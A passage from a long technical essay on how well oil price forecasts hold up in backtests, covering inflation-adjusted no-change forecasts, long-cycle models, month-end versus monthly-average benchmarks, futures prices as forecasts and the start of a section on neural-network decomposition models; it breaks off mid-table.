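Adding expected inflation to the no-change forecast made it slightly less accurate at one year. At five years, the adjustment lowered the mean squared prediction error (MSPE) by 14.5%, and the adjusted forecast correctly predicted the direction of the price change 81% of the time. With expected inflation of 2.5% a year, the adjustment raises a five-year forecast by 13%, from $60 to about $68.

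The rule is the no-change forecast of the *real* price converted into future dollars, so its predictive information is about the dollar, not oil. It scores well on direction because it always predicts a rise, and the price was higher five years later in 81% of cases.

The gain also needs explaining because it is much larger than inflation should produce. If the real price follows a random walk with the volatility that Hamilton found, the variance of its log after five years is about 0.45. Ignoring 13% inflation adds about 0.015 (0.12 squared) to the expected squared error, so correcting for it should lower the MSPE by roughly 3%.

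The rest came from a rising market. Suppose oil starts at $60 and inflation alone would raise it to $68 after five years. If its real price also rises by half, oil will cost $102, and the squared error of the inflation-adjusted forecast of $68 will be 34% smaller than that of the no-change forecast of $60. If the real price instead falls by 30%, oil will cost about $47.50, and the adjusted forecast's squared error will be 2.7 times that of the no-change forecast. Any rule that predicts an increase will look good in the first case and bad in the second.

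Mu and Ye checked this on annual prices. For 1998–2009, roughly the period Alquist and colleagues used, they found the same 15% gain at five years. For 1982–2010, which includes the long decline of the 1980s and 1990s, the adjusted forecast was 3% worse than the no-change forecast at five years and 28% worse at ten. The shorter period contains little more than two separate five-year spans, and oil happened to rise in both. Adjusting for expected inflation is still sensible, since there is no good reason to expect the real price to fall every year, but the 15% gain does not show how much the adjustment will help.

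### Trends and cycles over five and ten years

The strongest claim of long-run predictability is also from Mu and Ye. They split the log of the real oil price into parts:

log real price = trend + short cycle + long cycle + a permanent shift after 1973 + noise

The model was first estimated on data from 1861–1980 and used to forecast ahead. This was repeated with one more year of data each time, up to 2010. The model's short cycle lasts about six years and its long cycle 28 or 29. Random shocks keep changing the size and timing of both cycles, so neither repeats exactly.

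A cycle leads to bolder forecasts than mean reversion. If oil is at the top of the long cycle, at $114 against a trend of $60, a mean-reverting model predicts a slow fall towards $60. The long cycle in Mu and Ye's estimates implies a fall straight through the trend, to about $36 after 14 years, before the price recovers. (This holds the trend flat and ignores the short cycle.)

| Model of the real price | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
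|---|---|---|---|
| Linear trend, two cycles, 1973 shift | 1.106 | 0.524 | 0.282 |
| U-shaped trend, two cycles, 1973 shift | 1.054 | 0.516 | 0.326 |
| U-shaped trend, 1973 shift | 1.073 | 0.854 | 0.676 |
| U-shaped trend only | 0.947 | 0.504 | 0.445 |
| Hotelling's rule | 1.122 | 1.650 | 2.588 |

At one year, no model was significantly more accurate than the no-change forecast, and both cycle models were less accurate. At ten years, the U-shaped version with cycles cut the typical error from $36 to $21 in 2009 dollars. Hotelling's rule, which had been indistinguishable from no change over a few months, had more than two and a half times the MSPE of the no-change forecast at ten years. A researcher who ranked these models on one-year forecasts would have discarded the cycles and missed how inaccurate Hotelling's rule was at ten years.

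The ten-year gains are larger than simple mean reversion could produce, because its MSPE ratio cannot fall below 0.5. A cycle can produce a lower ratio because a high price now implies a low one later, which makes the no-change forecast especially inaccurate. The ratio is (1 + ρ) ÷ 2, where ρ is the correlation between today's gap from trend and the gap h years later. For Mu and Ye's long cycle alone, ρ is about −0.49 at ten years, which gives a ratio of about 0.26. Their results are therefore about what a real 29-year cycle would produce.

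A single fall and recovery in prices could also produce these results, and the test period contains just one such cycle. Real oil prices were very high in 1981, low in the middle of the period and high again by 2010. Those 30 years contain only six separate five-year spans and three separate ten-year spans. The ten-year test has 21 forecasts, but they overlap heavily, so even p-values as low as 0.002 should not be given much weight. Coin tosses would predict the direction correctly in all three separate decades one time in eight.

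Mu and Ye tried every starting year from 1981 and found that the cycle models generally remained the most accurate at five and ten years. Their preferred model also fitted the data up to 1980 best, and they count five complete long cycles since the late 1860s. But later starting years leave even fewer separate decades to test, and the earlier cycles took place in very different markets, some under American production controls. Mu and Ye also chose a model with two cycles and a 1973 shift after examining the whole record to 2010, so a forecaster in 1981 might well have chosen a different one.

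Their results for the nominal price look even better, with ratios of 0.320 at five years and 0.176 at ten. Much of that accuracy comes from the trend, which rises by about 4% a year in the estimates up to 1980 and 6% in those up to 2010. Continuing at 6% would raise the price by more than 80% in a decade, compared with 28% if oil kept up with inflation of 2.5%. The nominal price's past growth is a poor reason to expect 6% growth today, because it includes the high inflation of the 1970s.

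The simplest trend model, which has no cycles and ignores the 1973 shift, did as well at five years as the full model and much better than the version that added only the shift. In 1981 it implied that oil was far too expensive by the standards of the previous century, and the price then fell. Rubaszek's conclusion from structural models is consistent with this. But Mu and Ye's test starts after the 1973 break, so none of its forecasts was tested against a shift of that kind.

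## Repeating the backtests with month-end prices as the benchmark

Backtests of the real oil price usually forecast monthly averages, and their no-change forecast is the previous month's average. Suppose oil rises steadily from $70 to $80 during March and stays at $80 throughout April. The average is $75 for March and $80 for April, so the usual no-change forecast for April is $5 too low. Using the price on 31 March as the forecast would have given exactly $80. A model that predicts part of the rise from $75 to $80 can therefore appear to beat the random walk, even though the price had already reached $80 by the end of March.

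### What averaging does to a random walk

Suppose each day's price is the previous day's price plus an unpredictable shock with variance s², and a month has n trading days. A forecaster who uses the last price of this month to predict next month's average misses only next month's shocks. The first of these changes all n prices in the average, the second changes n − 1 of them, and the last changes one. Their weights in the error are therefore n/n, (n−1)/n and so on down to 1/n, and adding up the squares gives

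MSPE of the month-end forecast, one month ahead = s² × (n + 1)(2n + 1) ÷ 6n.

A forecaster who uses this month's average makes the same error, plus the gap between this month's last price and its average. That gap depends on this month's shocks, and the late ones count most, because they moved the last price fully but hardly affected the average:

extra MSPE from using the average = s² × (n − 1)(2n − 1) ÷ 6n.

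With 21 trading days, the first expression is 7.51 s² and the second 6.51 s². Each further month of horizon adds 21 s² to both forecasts' errors, so

MSPE ratio at h months = (7.51 + 21(h − 1)) ÷ (14.02 + 21(h − 1)).

| Horizon | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSPE ratio, month-end to average no-change | 0.536 | 0.884 | 0.945 | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.995 |
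| Reduction in MSPE | 46% | 12% | 5% | 3% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Correct directions | 74% | 61% | 58% | 55% | 54% | 52% |

The last row comes from predicting that the average price will rise whenever the month's last price is above the month's average, with normally distributed shocks. This rule gets the direction right 74% of the time, even though the daily price is unpredictable by construction.

Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden (2020), in *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil*, put the reduction for monthly or quarterly averages at "up to 45 percent", which is close to the 46% here. (The formula approaches 50% as the number of trading days grows.) McCarthy and Snudden (2025), in *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates*, also support the calculation with a simulation of 5,000 random walks, each with 30 years of data and 21-day months. The month-end forecast's typical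 error was 0.73 times that of the average-price forecast at one month and 0.94 times at three. Squaring these figures gives MSPE ratios of 0.53 and 0.88.

Averaging also makes past monthly changes appear to predict future ones. A price rise late in March lifts March's average a little and April's a lot, so both months show an increase. The economist Holbrook Working described this effect in 1960. For a random walk, the correlation between successive changes in the monthly average is

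(n² − 1) ÷ (4n² + 2),

or 0.25 with 21 trading days. A model that uses only past monthly averages can exploit this correlation to lower the MSPE by almost 7% at one month. In the tests by Alquist and colleagues, models that used only past real WTI prices improved on the no-change forecast by at most about 5%, so averaging alone could explain their whole advantage.

### Earlier results against the month-end benchmark

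Dividing a published MSPE ratio by the ratio in the table above gives a rough idea of how the model would compare with the month-end price. The next table shows the results for the 12-lag VAR that Alquist and colleagues tested on real WTI prices, and for Baumeister and Kilian's four-model combination, which forecast refiners' real cost of imported crude.

| Horizon | VAR, published | VAR, against month-end | Combination, published | Combination, against month-end |
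|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.896 | 1.67 | 0.875 | 1.63 |
| 3 months | 0.843 | 0.95 | 0.853 | 0.97 |
| 6 months | 0.988 | 1.05 | 0.935 | 0.99 |
| 12 months | – | – | 0.848 | 0.87 |
| 18 months | – | – | 0.829 | 0.84 |
| 24 months | – | – | 0.852 | 0.86 |

At one month, both would have been far less accurate than the latest price. Their advantage at three months shrinks to 3–5%, but the combination's advantage at one to two years hardly changes. The conversion assumes that daily prices follow a random walk, and it is rougher for refiners' costs, which have no daily price.

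In *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil*, Benmoussa and colleagues re-tested the models against a new benchmark based on monthly closing prices. This benchmark was more accurate than the usual no-change forecast. Only forecasts based on futures prices significantly outperformed it, and only at horizons of more than six months.

In 2023, Ellwanger and Snudden found that the month-end price was significantly more accurate than the monthly average at predicting the real oil price up to a year ahead. At one month, every existing forecast that had beaten the monthly average did worse than the month-end price. This is consistent with the calculation, since the best real-time forecasts in Baumeister and Kilian's 2011 study lowered the MSPE by 25% at one month, well below the calculated 46%.

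In *A Reappraisal of Real-time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil*, Benyo, Ellwanger and Snudden (2025) re-evaluated those real-time forecasts against the month-end price. No model consistently achieved a significant improvement at short horizons. At longer horizons, only futures-based forecasts did, as before.

A separate 2025 study by Ellwanger and Snudden examined newer VARs from Baumeister, Korobilis and Lee (2020). The 2020 paper had found world industrial production to be one of the most useful predictors of real oil prices and had built a broader index of global economic conditions. At horizons under a year, the VARs did not forecast significantly better than the month-end price. Using the average price as the benchmark also distorted the Diebold-Mariano test enough to change conclusions at horizons up to 18 months.

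A benchmark less than 2% worse at 18 months can change the result of a significance test because the result depends on how consistent the difference in squared errors is, not on its size relative to the MSPE. Suppose we test the month-end price as a "model" against the average price on 20 years of monthly forecasts. If daily shocks are normally distributed with constant variance, the typical test statistic is about 6.0 at one month, 2.7 at three, 1.3 at 12 and 1.0 at 18. At 18 months, the statistic would exceed a cut-off of two about one time in six, compared with one in 40 if the two forecasts were equally accurate.

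Ellwanger and Snudden co-wrote all four re-tests, so these are not independent replications. But the main effect follows from simple arithmetic, and it also appears in exchange rates. McCarthy and Snudden tested one-month forecasts of average nominal exchange rates, using models that included month-end or daily data. Depending on the model, the forecasts significantly beat the monthly average in 74% to 80% of countries. When they compared the same forecasts with the month-end rate, the share fell to 3% or 4%, about what chance would produce in a test at the 5% level.

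Models can beat the month-end benchmark, though. For real exchange rates measured against a basket of trading partners' currencies, one of the models significantly outperformed it in 56% of countries. The weak results for oil are therefore evidence about oil prices, not only about how hard the benchmark is to beat.

Futures prices also benefit from the averaging effect. In *Futures prices are useful predictors of the spot price of crude oil*, Ellwanger and Snudden used month-end futures prices to forecast average spot prices. The forecasts improved on the average-price benchmark by 40% at one month, and the gains were statistically significant up to 12 months. For horizons up to a year, their main test covered WTI from January 1992 to January 2021.

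The 40% gain at one month is weak evidence that futures contain special information about the future, because under a random walk the month-end spot price alone would give a gain of 46%. The main lesson at this horizon is to use a recent price. Averaging futures prices causes a further problem, which Ellwanger and Snudden describe. The front-month contract normally changes around the 21st of the month, so a monthly average combines prices for two different delivery months. (Whether futures help beyond a year is a separate matter.)

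### Investment and hedging

Predicting a rise in the monthly average does not necessarily help anyone make money. In the opening example, a forecaster at the end of March can correctly predict that the average will rise from $75 to $80, but by then nobody can buy oil at $75. The forecast still helps an airline budget for April's fuel, because $80 is a better estimate than $75. If the airline hedges by buying futures at about $80, it reduces its risk but should not expect to save money.

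Conlon, Cotter and Eyiah-Donkor (2023), in *Forecasting the price of oil*, tested combinations of forecasts on both monthly average and month-end prices. For monthly averages, the combinations significantly reduced squared errors and predicted the direction of price changes better than chance at every horizon up to 24 months. For month-end prices, almost all horizons showed no significant improvement on either measure.

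The averaging effect is large enough to explain this contrast at one month, but at 24 months it is only about 1%, so the loss of the gains is harder to explain. The gains may already have been close to the threshold of significance. The result still weakens the evidence that combinations can forecast one to two years ahead, and it comes from researchers who were not involved in the other re-tests.

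Conlon and colleagues also used the month-end forecasts to guide investment and hedging decisions. When a model predicts a rise, an investor might hold more oil futures, while an oil producer might hedge less of its output by selling fewer futures. The forecasts did not give investors significantly better results.

The forecasts may still have had value, because investment returns vary so much that a real gain can be hard to detect. If a strategy raised annual returns by 5 percentage points on average, and the annual gain had a standard deviation of 20 points, it would take 64 years for a typical result to reach two standard errors. But without a clear financial benefit, an investor or producer has little reason to trade on these forecasts.

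### When the average price is the right target

Many people still need to forecast average prices. Bjørnland and colleagues point out that average oil prices feed into inflation forecasts, and that companies plan around average costs over a billing or budgeting period. Similarly, if an oil field sells its output every day, its annual revenue depends on prices throughout the year, and the price on 31 December matters little.

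This is a good reason to forecast the average, but it doesn't justify using last month's average as the benchmark. If daily prices follow a random walk, the latest price is also the best forecast of any future average.

Bjørnland and colleagues keep the usual benchmark in their study of real prices because, they say, the consumer price index is monthly and so they cannot use month-end prices. But a researcher can divide the month-end oil price by that month's index, and the mismatch in timing adds little error. With inflation at 2.5% a year, consumer prices rise by about 0.1% in half a month, while the month-end oil price typically differs from the monthly average by about 6%, assuming daily returns are as volatile as in Matilla-García's crude data. Bjørnland and colleagues' finding that a quantile VAR improves median forecasts by 2% to 5% does not depend on the no-change benchmark, because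 the comparison is with other Bayesian VARs.

A fair comparison should also give the models recent prices. A VAR that starts from March's average of $75 is at a disadvantage against a benchmark that starts from $80, even if the VAR has correctly estimated how demand affects oil prices. Researchers can remove this disadvantage in several ways:

- Estimate the model on month-end prices and use its forecast of the next month-end price as the forecast of the average.
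- Model daily prices, forecast each day of the month and average the forecasts.
- Regress the future monthly average directly on the latest daily price.

In McCarthy and Snudden's exchange-rate tests, the first method was about as accurate as the second, so a complicated daily model may be unnecessary. For real exchange rates against a single currency, using month-end instead of average data cut the models' typical error by 12% one month ahead and 1% 12 months ahead.

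In *Carpe diem*, Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden (2026) found that including daily prices almost halved the forecast error of some existing oil price models. They also showed for the first time that models of the real oil price could outperform the month-end benchmark at short horizons. Their replication data cover 1973 to 2021.

Most of the improvement probably comes from removing the models' earlier disadvantage. If oil prices follow a random walk, the best model that uses only past monthly averages has an MSPE ratio of about 0.93 at one month, while the month-end price has a ratio of 0.54. Switching from that model to the month-end price lowers the MSPE by 43% without any real predictability in prices. The new part of the result is any further improvement from models that also beat the month-end price.

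In *Point forecasts of the price of crude oil*, Nonejad (2024) also tried to beat the month-end benchmark, using fractionally integrated models. Shocks can fade much more slowly in these models than in an ordinary mean-reverting model. The share of a shock that remains after k months is roughly proportional to k^(d−1), where d = 1 gives a random walk. If d is 0.8, about half of a shock remains after a year and 38% after five years. If the shock instead halved every year, only 3% would remain after five years. Fractional integration is therefore a plausible way to model oil prices that seem close to a random walk from month to month but may still revert over many years.

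### Which earlier results survive

Most of the evidence that VARs can forecast real oil prices less than a year ahead disappears when the benchmark is the month-end price. Failures against the usual benchmark become more convincing, because a model that cannot beat last month's average price is unlikely to beat the month-end price, which is a more accurate forecast.

Averaging the oil price cannot, however, explain the raw-material results, with gains of 22% and 25% at three months, because Alquist and colleagues used month-end prices when they tested forecasts of nominal WTI. But Conlon and colleagues found largely negative results with month-end prices, which is a reason to doubt that such gains would hold more generally.

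The evidence is mixed for forecasts one to two years ahead. The rough conversion leaves most of the gain that Baumeister and Kilian reported for combinations, which falls from 15% to 14% at two years. But the original gain was probably overstated, and Conlon and colleagues found little or no predictability in month-end prices at similar horizons. The combinations may help predict average prices at these horizons, but the evidence is much weaker than the original tests suggested. Futures-based forecasts have held up better beyond six months.

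Averaging over a whole year, as many long historical price series do, has a much larger effect. With 252 trading days, using the year-end price as the benchmark instead would lower the benchmark's MSPE by about 50% at one year, 7% at five years and 3% at ten. If Mu and Ye's annual prices are averages of this kind, the MSPE ratio of their U-shaped trend model at one year would rise from 0.947 to about 1.9, turning a small advantage into a large disadvantage. The ratio of their preferred cycle model would rise only from 0.524 to 0.56 at five years and from 0.282 to 0.29 at ten, so the main reason to doubt those results would still be the small number of separate periods.

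## Futures prices as forecasts one to seven years ahead

Forecasts based on futures prices did better than most others against the month-end benchmark, at least beyond six months. They also extend further ahead than most model forecasts, because traders can agree a price today for oil delivered up to seven years from now. The forecast is the futures price itself, so it requires no estimation and anyone can look it up. For example, if oil costs $90 today and the five-year futures price is $70, the forecast for five years ahead is $70.

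### What a futures price measures

Someone who buys the five-year future at $70 makes a profit if oil turns out to cost more than that. If traders cared only about their average profit, they would buy or sell until the futures price equalled the price they expected. But they also care about risk. An oil producer may accept less than the expected price in order to lock in its revenue, and whoever takes over the risk wants to be paid for it. Baumeister and Kilian (2016), in *A General Approach to Recovering Market Expectations from Futures Prices*, therefore write

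futures price = expected spot price + risk premium.

The premium is negative when the futures price is below the expected price. For example, if traders expect oil to cost $80 in five years and buyers of futures require an extra 2% a year, the futures price is about $72.50 and the premium is −$7.50. Nobody can observe the premium directly, and it may change from month to month.

Storage also ties the futures price to today's price. In 1942 Holbrook Working criticized economists for assuming that expectations affect futures prices more than spot prices. Because traders can store oil, news of a coming shortage raises both prices, so the gap between them may reveal little about the future. The gap also depends on the convenience yield, which is the benefit of having oil on hand. Alquist and Kilian (2010), in *What Do We Learn from the Price of Crude Oil Futures?*, show that when companies become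 more worried about a supply shortfall, the spot price can jump relative to futures and then decline gradually, in which case the futures price correctly forecasts the direction of the change.

Central banks have often treated futures prices as the market's forecast. Alquist and colleagues report that the European Central Bank used them in its inflation forecasts and the International Monetary Fund used them to predict spot prices. In 2004 Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan cited the six-year contract when assessing the long-run supply price of oil, and his colleagues Ben Bernanke and Edward Gramlich made similar statements.

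Oil companies seem to have been more sceptical. Industry sources told Alquist and Kilian that companies did not rely on distant contracts, because a single trader could move the price by several dollars by signing a couple of them. But in a 2014 study, the economist Ryan Kellogg found that futures prices explained drilling decisions better than a random walk did. He used the 18-month contract, which has a much shorter horizon than six years.

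### The older results

Early tests were mildly favourable. Chinn, LeBlanc and Coibion (2005), in *The Predictive Content of Energy Futures*, found that oil futures were unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average, and forecast slightly better than time-series models. Alquist and Kilian tested WTI futures on a longer sample, from January 1991 to February 2007, and found an MSPE ratio of 1.17 at 12 months. When Alquist and colleagues extended the test to December 2009, the ratio fell to 0.94, or 0.93 using daily prices going back to 1986.

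Adding less than three years of data reversed the ranking. The average squared error of the no-change forecast at 12 months rose from 66 to 303, so the 34 added months, which include the 2008 price collapse, account for about four-fifths of the total squared error in the longer test. The published figures imply a ratio of roughly 0.89 for those months alone, though the estimate is inexact because the source of the spot prices also changed. If the daily test stops in March 2008, the ratio is above 1.

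Beyond one year, futures were consistently less accurate than the no-change forecast:

| Horizon | First forecast | Daily prices tested | MSPE ratio | Correct directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | November 1990 | 3,283 | 1.16 | 52% |
| 3 years | May 1991 | 515 | 1.17 | 52% |
| 4 years | November 1995 | 194 | 1.21 | 29% |
| 5 years | November 1997 | 154 | 1.28 | 25% |
| 6 years | November 1997 | 134 | 1.16 | 28% |
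| 7 years | November 1997 | 22 | 1.24 | 50% |

Alquist and colleagues concluded that, at six years, central bankers would have been much better off using the no-change forecast than the contract Greenspan had cited. Long-run futures forecasts still did not beat the no-change forecast when the test used only June and December contracts, which trade most. Over 1998–2010 the ratios were 0.91 at one year, 1.01 at two and 1.27 at three. They also tried using the futures price only when it differed from the spot price by more than 5%, and the spot price otherwise. This lowered the MSPE by up to 6% at short horizons but was much less accurate than the no-change forecast beyond a year.

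Five-year futures prices were wrong about the direction of change three times out of four. Most implied that oil would get cheaper during a period when it became much more expensive. The forecasts date from 1997 to 2005 at the latest, because their outcomes had to be known by about 2010. The 154 prices therefore cover the same long rise and come close to being a single observation.

Alquist and colleagues warned that more data could overturn their findings, and they considered even 15 years too short for a reliable test. In the late 1990s, someone using their methods would have found the one-year contract much more accurate than a no-change forecast. Two- and three-year contracts had also looked good at first.

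### The reversal after 2014

More data overturned the earlier results. Ellwanger and Snudden found that whenever the test period extends past 2014, futures are significantly more accurate than the no-change forecast at horizons from one to five years. The result is particularly strong beyond two years, and it holds for nominal and real prices and for Brent, WTI and refiners' costs. Averaging prices over the month cannot explain it, since using month-end prices instead improves the no-change forecast by only about 0.5% at five years.

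However, both results can be correct, because the two five-year tests share no forecasts. Ellwanger and Snudden's data on five-year contracts run from August 2007 to January 2021, so the forecasts they could score were made between August 2007 and January 2016. The forecasts in the older test had all been made by about 2005.

The new five-year test also covers only 13 and a half years, less than the 15 years that Alquist and colleagues considered too short. It contains fewer than three separate five-year periods, and about 70% of its outcomes fall after 2014. The evidence at two years is considerably better because the data begin in May 1995, which allows about 12 separate two-year periods and includes much of the long rise in prices before 2008.

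Whether the improvement will last depends on why it happened. More active trading could have made distant futures prices more informative, or risk premia could have shrunk. Oil prices may also just have happened to move in a way that made futures forecasts more accurate.

### Did deeper trading make futures more accurate?

Ellwanger and Snudden point out that the improvement coincided with an increase in trading. A price on which hundreds of traders have staked money plausibly contains more information than one set by two or three.

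But the random errors caused by thin trading are too small to explain the older results. Suppose these errors had a standard deviation of $5, in line with the industry's complaint, and the typical five-year error of a no-change forecast was $39. The noise would raise the mean squared prediction error (MSPE) by (5 ÷ 39)², or 1.6%, whereas the MSPE of the five-year futures forecast was 28% higher than that of the no-change forecast. Thin trading could add more error if distant prices stayed out of date for months.

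The timing also fits poorly with light trading as the explanation. One-year futures forecast well in the 1990s, when trading was light, and badly in the years before 2008, when it was growing. Alquist and colleagues also found that trading declines smoothly as contracts get longer, with no sudden drop after 12 months that could explain why the MSPE ratio jumped from 0.93 at one year to 1.16 at two.

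### Did risk premia change?

If the futures price is the expected price plus a premium, subtracting the premium should give a better forecast. Baumeister and Kilian estimate the premium by checking whether information available at the time predicts the payoff from holding a future until it expires:

(S(t+h) − F) ÷ F = a + b × x(t) + error

The expected spot price is F × (1 + a + b × x(t)), where F is the futures price and x(t) stands for variables such as oil stocks, interest rates or the state of the economy. If the futures price is $80 and the regression predicts a payoff of 5%, the expected spot price is $84 and the premium is −$4.

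They compared 17 versions, with data up to June 2014. Estimates of the premium on the 12-month contract for the same month differed by as much as $61 between versions. They used MSPE to choose among them, because in theory the true expected price has the lowest possible MSPE, and selected a model by James Hamilton and Cynthia Wu that infers the premium from futures prices alone. It implies that for most of 2010 to 2013 traders expected a price of about $90 a year ahead, even though the futures price fluctuated. It also implies that in mid-2008 traders expected a price well below the 12-month futures price, though they did not anticipate the collapse later that year.

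Baumeister and Kilian largely attribute the poor forecasts from futures prices between 2003 and mid-2008 to changes in the risk premium. But their method counts every predictable error as part of that premium. Traders who were indifferent to risk but slow to realise that oil had become more expensive would also make errors that an economist could predict when looking back with the full sample. A better test is to estimate the premium using only data available at the time. The evidence from such tests is tentative, and favours futures prices adjusted for the premium only up to nine months ahead.

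A changed premium is also hard to reconcile with the reversal at five years. With the same typical error of $39 and an expected price of $80, the futures price would have to be about $21 below the expected price for a constant premium to raise the MSPE by 28%. Buyers would then earn roughly 6% a year for bearing the risk. In the models, the average premium on one-year contracts was only slightly below zero before 2004.

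Economists also disagree about how the premium changed next. In all 17 versions, the average premium fell further in 2004, which should have made unadjusted futures worse forecasts. But Hamilton and Wu argue that investment funds entering the market reduced the premium from 2005 onwards. Better estimates for one-year contracts would not resolve the disagreement, because the reversal is strongest at longer horizons.

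### Traders who learn from past prices

Leduc, Moran and Vigfusson (2016), in *Learning in the Oil Futures Markets*, explain the same errors differently. Like Schwartz and Smith, they split the price into a long-run level and temporary deviations, but traders in their model cannot observe either part and must infer both from past spot prices. Futures prices reflect these estimates.

Suppose oil has been at $30 for years and jumps to $40. If traders think the whole rise is temporary, the five-year futures price stays near $30. If they think half of it will last, the futures price rises to about $35. When a rise turns out to be permanent, traders are repeatedly surprised, and they gradually start treating new price rises as permanent too.

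This fits the history of the futures market quite well. In the 1990s the spot price kept returning to about $18, as futures prices implied it would. After 2000 it began to climb from about $27 to more than $135, but distant futures stayed below $20 until 2003. By the spring of 2008 traders had adjusted to higher prices, and futures prices implied that oil would still cost about $135 five years later. The spot price then collapsed, and by the end of the year distant futures had fallen to about $60. When oil halved in price in 2014, futures prices at first implied a recovery to about $80, but a year later distant futures were only about $55.

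The accuracy of futures therefore depended on whether price swings reversed. Two invented forecasts, loosely based on these episodes, show how strongly this can affect a test:

| | Spot price | Five-year future | Price five years later | Ratio of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rise that continues | $30 | $20 | $80 | 1.44 |
| A high price that falls back | $100 | $85 | $50 | 0.49 |

Together, the two cases give a ratio of 0.97. A test's result therefore depends on its mix of cases, and futures will do badly if most are like the first and well if most are like the second. The older five-year test consists almost entirely of forecasts made early in the long rise. Ellwanger and Snudden's test begins after most of that rise and includes the forecasts made before the 2014 collapse.

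This explanation fits the evidence best of the three. It explains why futures forecast well in the 1990s and poorly afterwards, which deeper trading does not, and it doesn't require an implausibly large risk premium. If it is right, the recent success could end if oil prices shift permanently again. Leduc and colleagues leave risk premia out of their model but accept that they mattered in early 2008, so risk premia may also be part of the explanation.

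Their results also cast doubt on how much distant futures prices add to a forecast. If a fairly simple calculation from past spot prices can reproduce the main movements in futures prices, a model of slow mean reversion might give much the same five-year forecast.

### Evidence from other commodities

Other commodities provide more data for testing futures forecasts. Farag, Snudden and Upton (2024) examined 17 energy, metal and agricultural commodities in *Can Futures Prices Predict the Real Price of Primary Commodities?* For most, futures forecast average prices better than the month-end price did. They attribute the earlier mixed results to the choice of test period and the use of monthly averages. An IMF working paper, *Do Commodity Futures Help Forecast Spot Prices?* (2011), had already found that futures forecasts for ten commodities were hard to improve on at horizons of up to two years.

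These results make it less likely that the success in oil is pure luck. But they are weaker evidence than 17 independent tests would be, because a global boom or recession moves many commodity prices at once. Snudden also co-wrote the study that reported the reversal for oil.

### Tests that include 2022 and 2026

When the Strait of Hormuz closed in 2026, futures prices rose much less than many people expected, and economists argued over whether traders were too optimistic. The dispute prompted three Federal Reserve economists, Haag, Hottman and Tinkham (2026), to test futures again in *Revisiting the Forecasting Potential of Futures Prices*. They used month-end data from 2005 onwards and forecast up to 12 months ahead. They grouped the forecasts by how far the futures price was from the spot price, using the price of the contract about to expire as the spot price.

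They report ratios of typical errors. Squaring these gives the following MSPE ratios at 12 months. The last column compares futures with a forecast that part of the past year's price change will reverse.

| 12-month futures price | Brent, against no change | WTI, against no change | Brent, against partial reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 15% below spot | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 5–15% below spot | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
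| 5–15% above spot | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| At least 15% above spot | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

Futures did best when they were far from the spot price, and therefore from the no-change forecast. The 2011 IMF paper found that accuracy did not depend on this gap, but its data ended before the swings of the following 15 years. Futures also beat the partial-reversal forecast, even though Haag and colleagues estimated that forecast on the whole sample, which gave it the advantage of hindsight. One-year futures therefore seem to reflect more than an expectation that recent price changes will reverse.

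The ratios of 0.17 and 0.18 are very low, but they probably come mainly from the 2022 shortage, which would make them one success rather than many. Wheat gives another reason for caution, because when three-month wheat futures were at least 15% below the spot price, their MSPE was about six times that of a no-change forecast.

Futures prices were also biased. Haag and colleagues regressed the change in the Brent price over the next 12 months on the gap between futures and spot prices. Their estimates imply that when the futures price was 10% below spot, oil fell by about 13% on average over the following year. When it was 10% above, oil rose by about 27%. The futures price gave the right direction but understated the move. In Alquist and Kilian's older data, which ended in 2007, the coefficient on this gap for WTI was 0.73, so the spot price tended to move less than the gap indicated. In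 the new data, the coefficient is 1.46. Using the old estimate to correct futures-based forecasts would therefore have adjusted them in the wrong direction.

The new test includes only part of the 2026 shock. Its last 12-month forecast was made in July 2025 and is scored against the July 2026 price, so its errors include the failure of futures prices to anticipate the war. But 12-month forecasts made after the strait closed can't be scored until 2027. Physical cargoes also cost far more than front-month futures during the shortage, so a test using cargo prices as the spot price could give quite different results for that period.

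The war may worsen the record of futures as five-year forecasts. If oil cost $75 in late 2021 and the five-year future was $60, then with Brent at about $92 in early December 2026, the squared error of the futures forecast would be more than three and a half times that of a no-change forecast.

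## Backtests of neural networks and decomposition models

If past spot prices contain much of the information in futures prices, a flexible enough model might extract it from spot prices alone. Engineers, computer scientists and management researchers have tried to do this with neural networks. Many of their models split the oil price into fast-moving and slow-moving components and forecast each one separately.

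### Splitting the price and forecasting the parts

The method that Xiong and colleagues use, and one of the most common, is empirical mode decomposition (EMD). Unlike Mu and Ye's model, it doesn't fix the number of cycles in advance. It removes the quickest fluctuations first and then works towards slower ones:

1. Find every local peak and trough in the price series.
2. Draw one smooth curve through the peaks and another through the troughs.
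3. Subtract the average of the two curves from the series. Repeat these three steps on the result until it swings evenly around zero. This is the fastest component.
4. Subtract that component from the original series and start again on the remainder to find the next-fastest one.
5. Stop when the remainder has too few peaks and troughs to continue.

The components add up to the original price, so a price of $84 might consist of a trend of $70, a slow swing of +$11 and a fast one of +$3. The forecaster fits a separate neural network to each component, then adds up the forecasts or combines them with another network, as Xiong and colleagues did.

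A simple neural network calculates several weighted sums of its inputs, passes each through an S-shaped curve and adds up the results with another set of weights. This makes it very flexible, but also easy to overfit. The networks in Xiong and colleagues' test had 15 of these intermediate sums and could use up to 36 past weeks as inputs. A network that used all 36 would have 571 coefficients and fewer than 400 training examples. (A selection procedure could choose fewer inputs.)

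Splitting the price into fast and slow movements could help because they fade at different speeds, as in the earlier example of a price gap with two parts. Separate networks could forecast that the fast part will disappear while the slow part persists. But over several years the largest errors come from unexpected shifts in the trend, and splitting past prices does not help predict them.

EMD is also least reliable at the end of the series, where every forecast starts. If oil has just risen to $84, nobody yet knows whether that is a peak, so the curves through the peaks and troughs can be badly wrong there. Xiong and colleagues added a correction that uses the slopes between recent peaks and troughs to place artificial ones beyond each end of the data.

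### Forecasts 4 to 24 weeks ahead

Xiong and colleagues tested nine models: a plain network, an EMD hybrid and an EMD hybrid with the end correction, each with the iterated, direct and multiple-output strategies. They used 626 weekly WTI prices from January 2000 to December 2011 and held out the last 208 for testing. The table shows the SMAPE (average percentage error) of the no-change forecast and of the best network of each kind.

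| Horizon | No change | Best plain network | Best hybrid | Networks that beat no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
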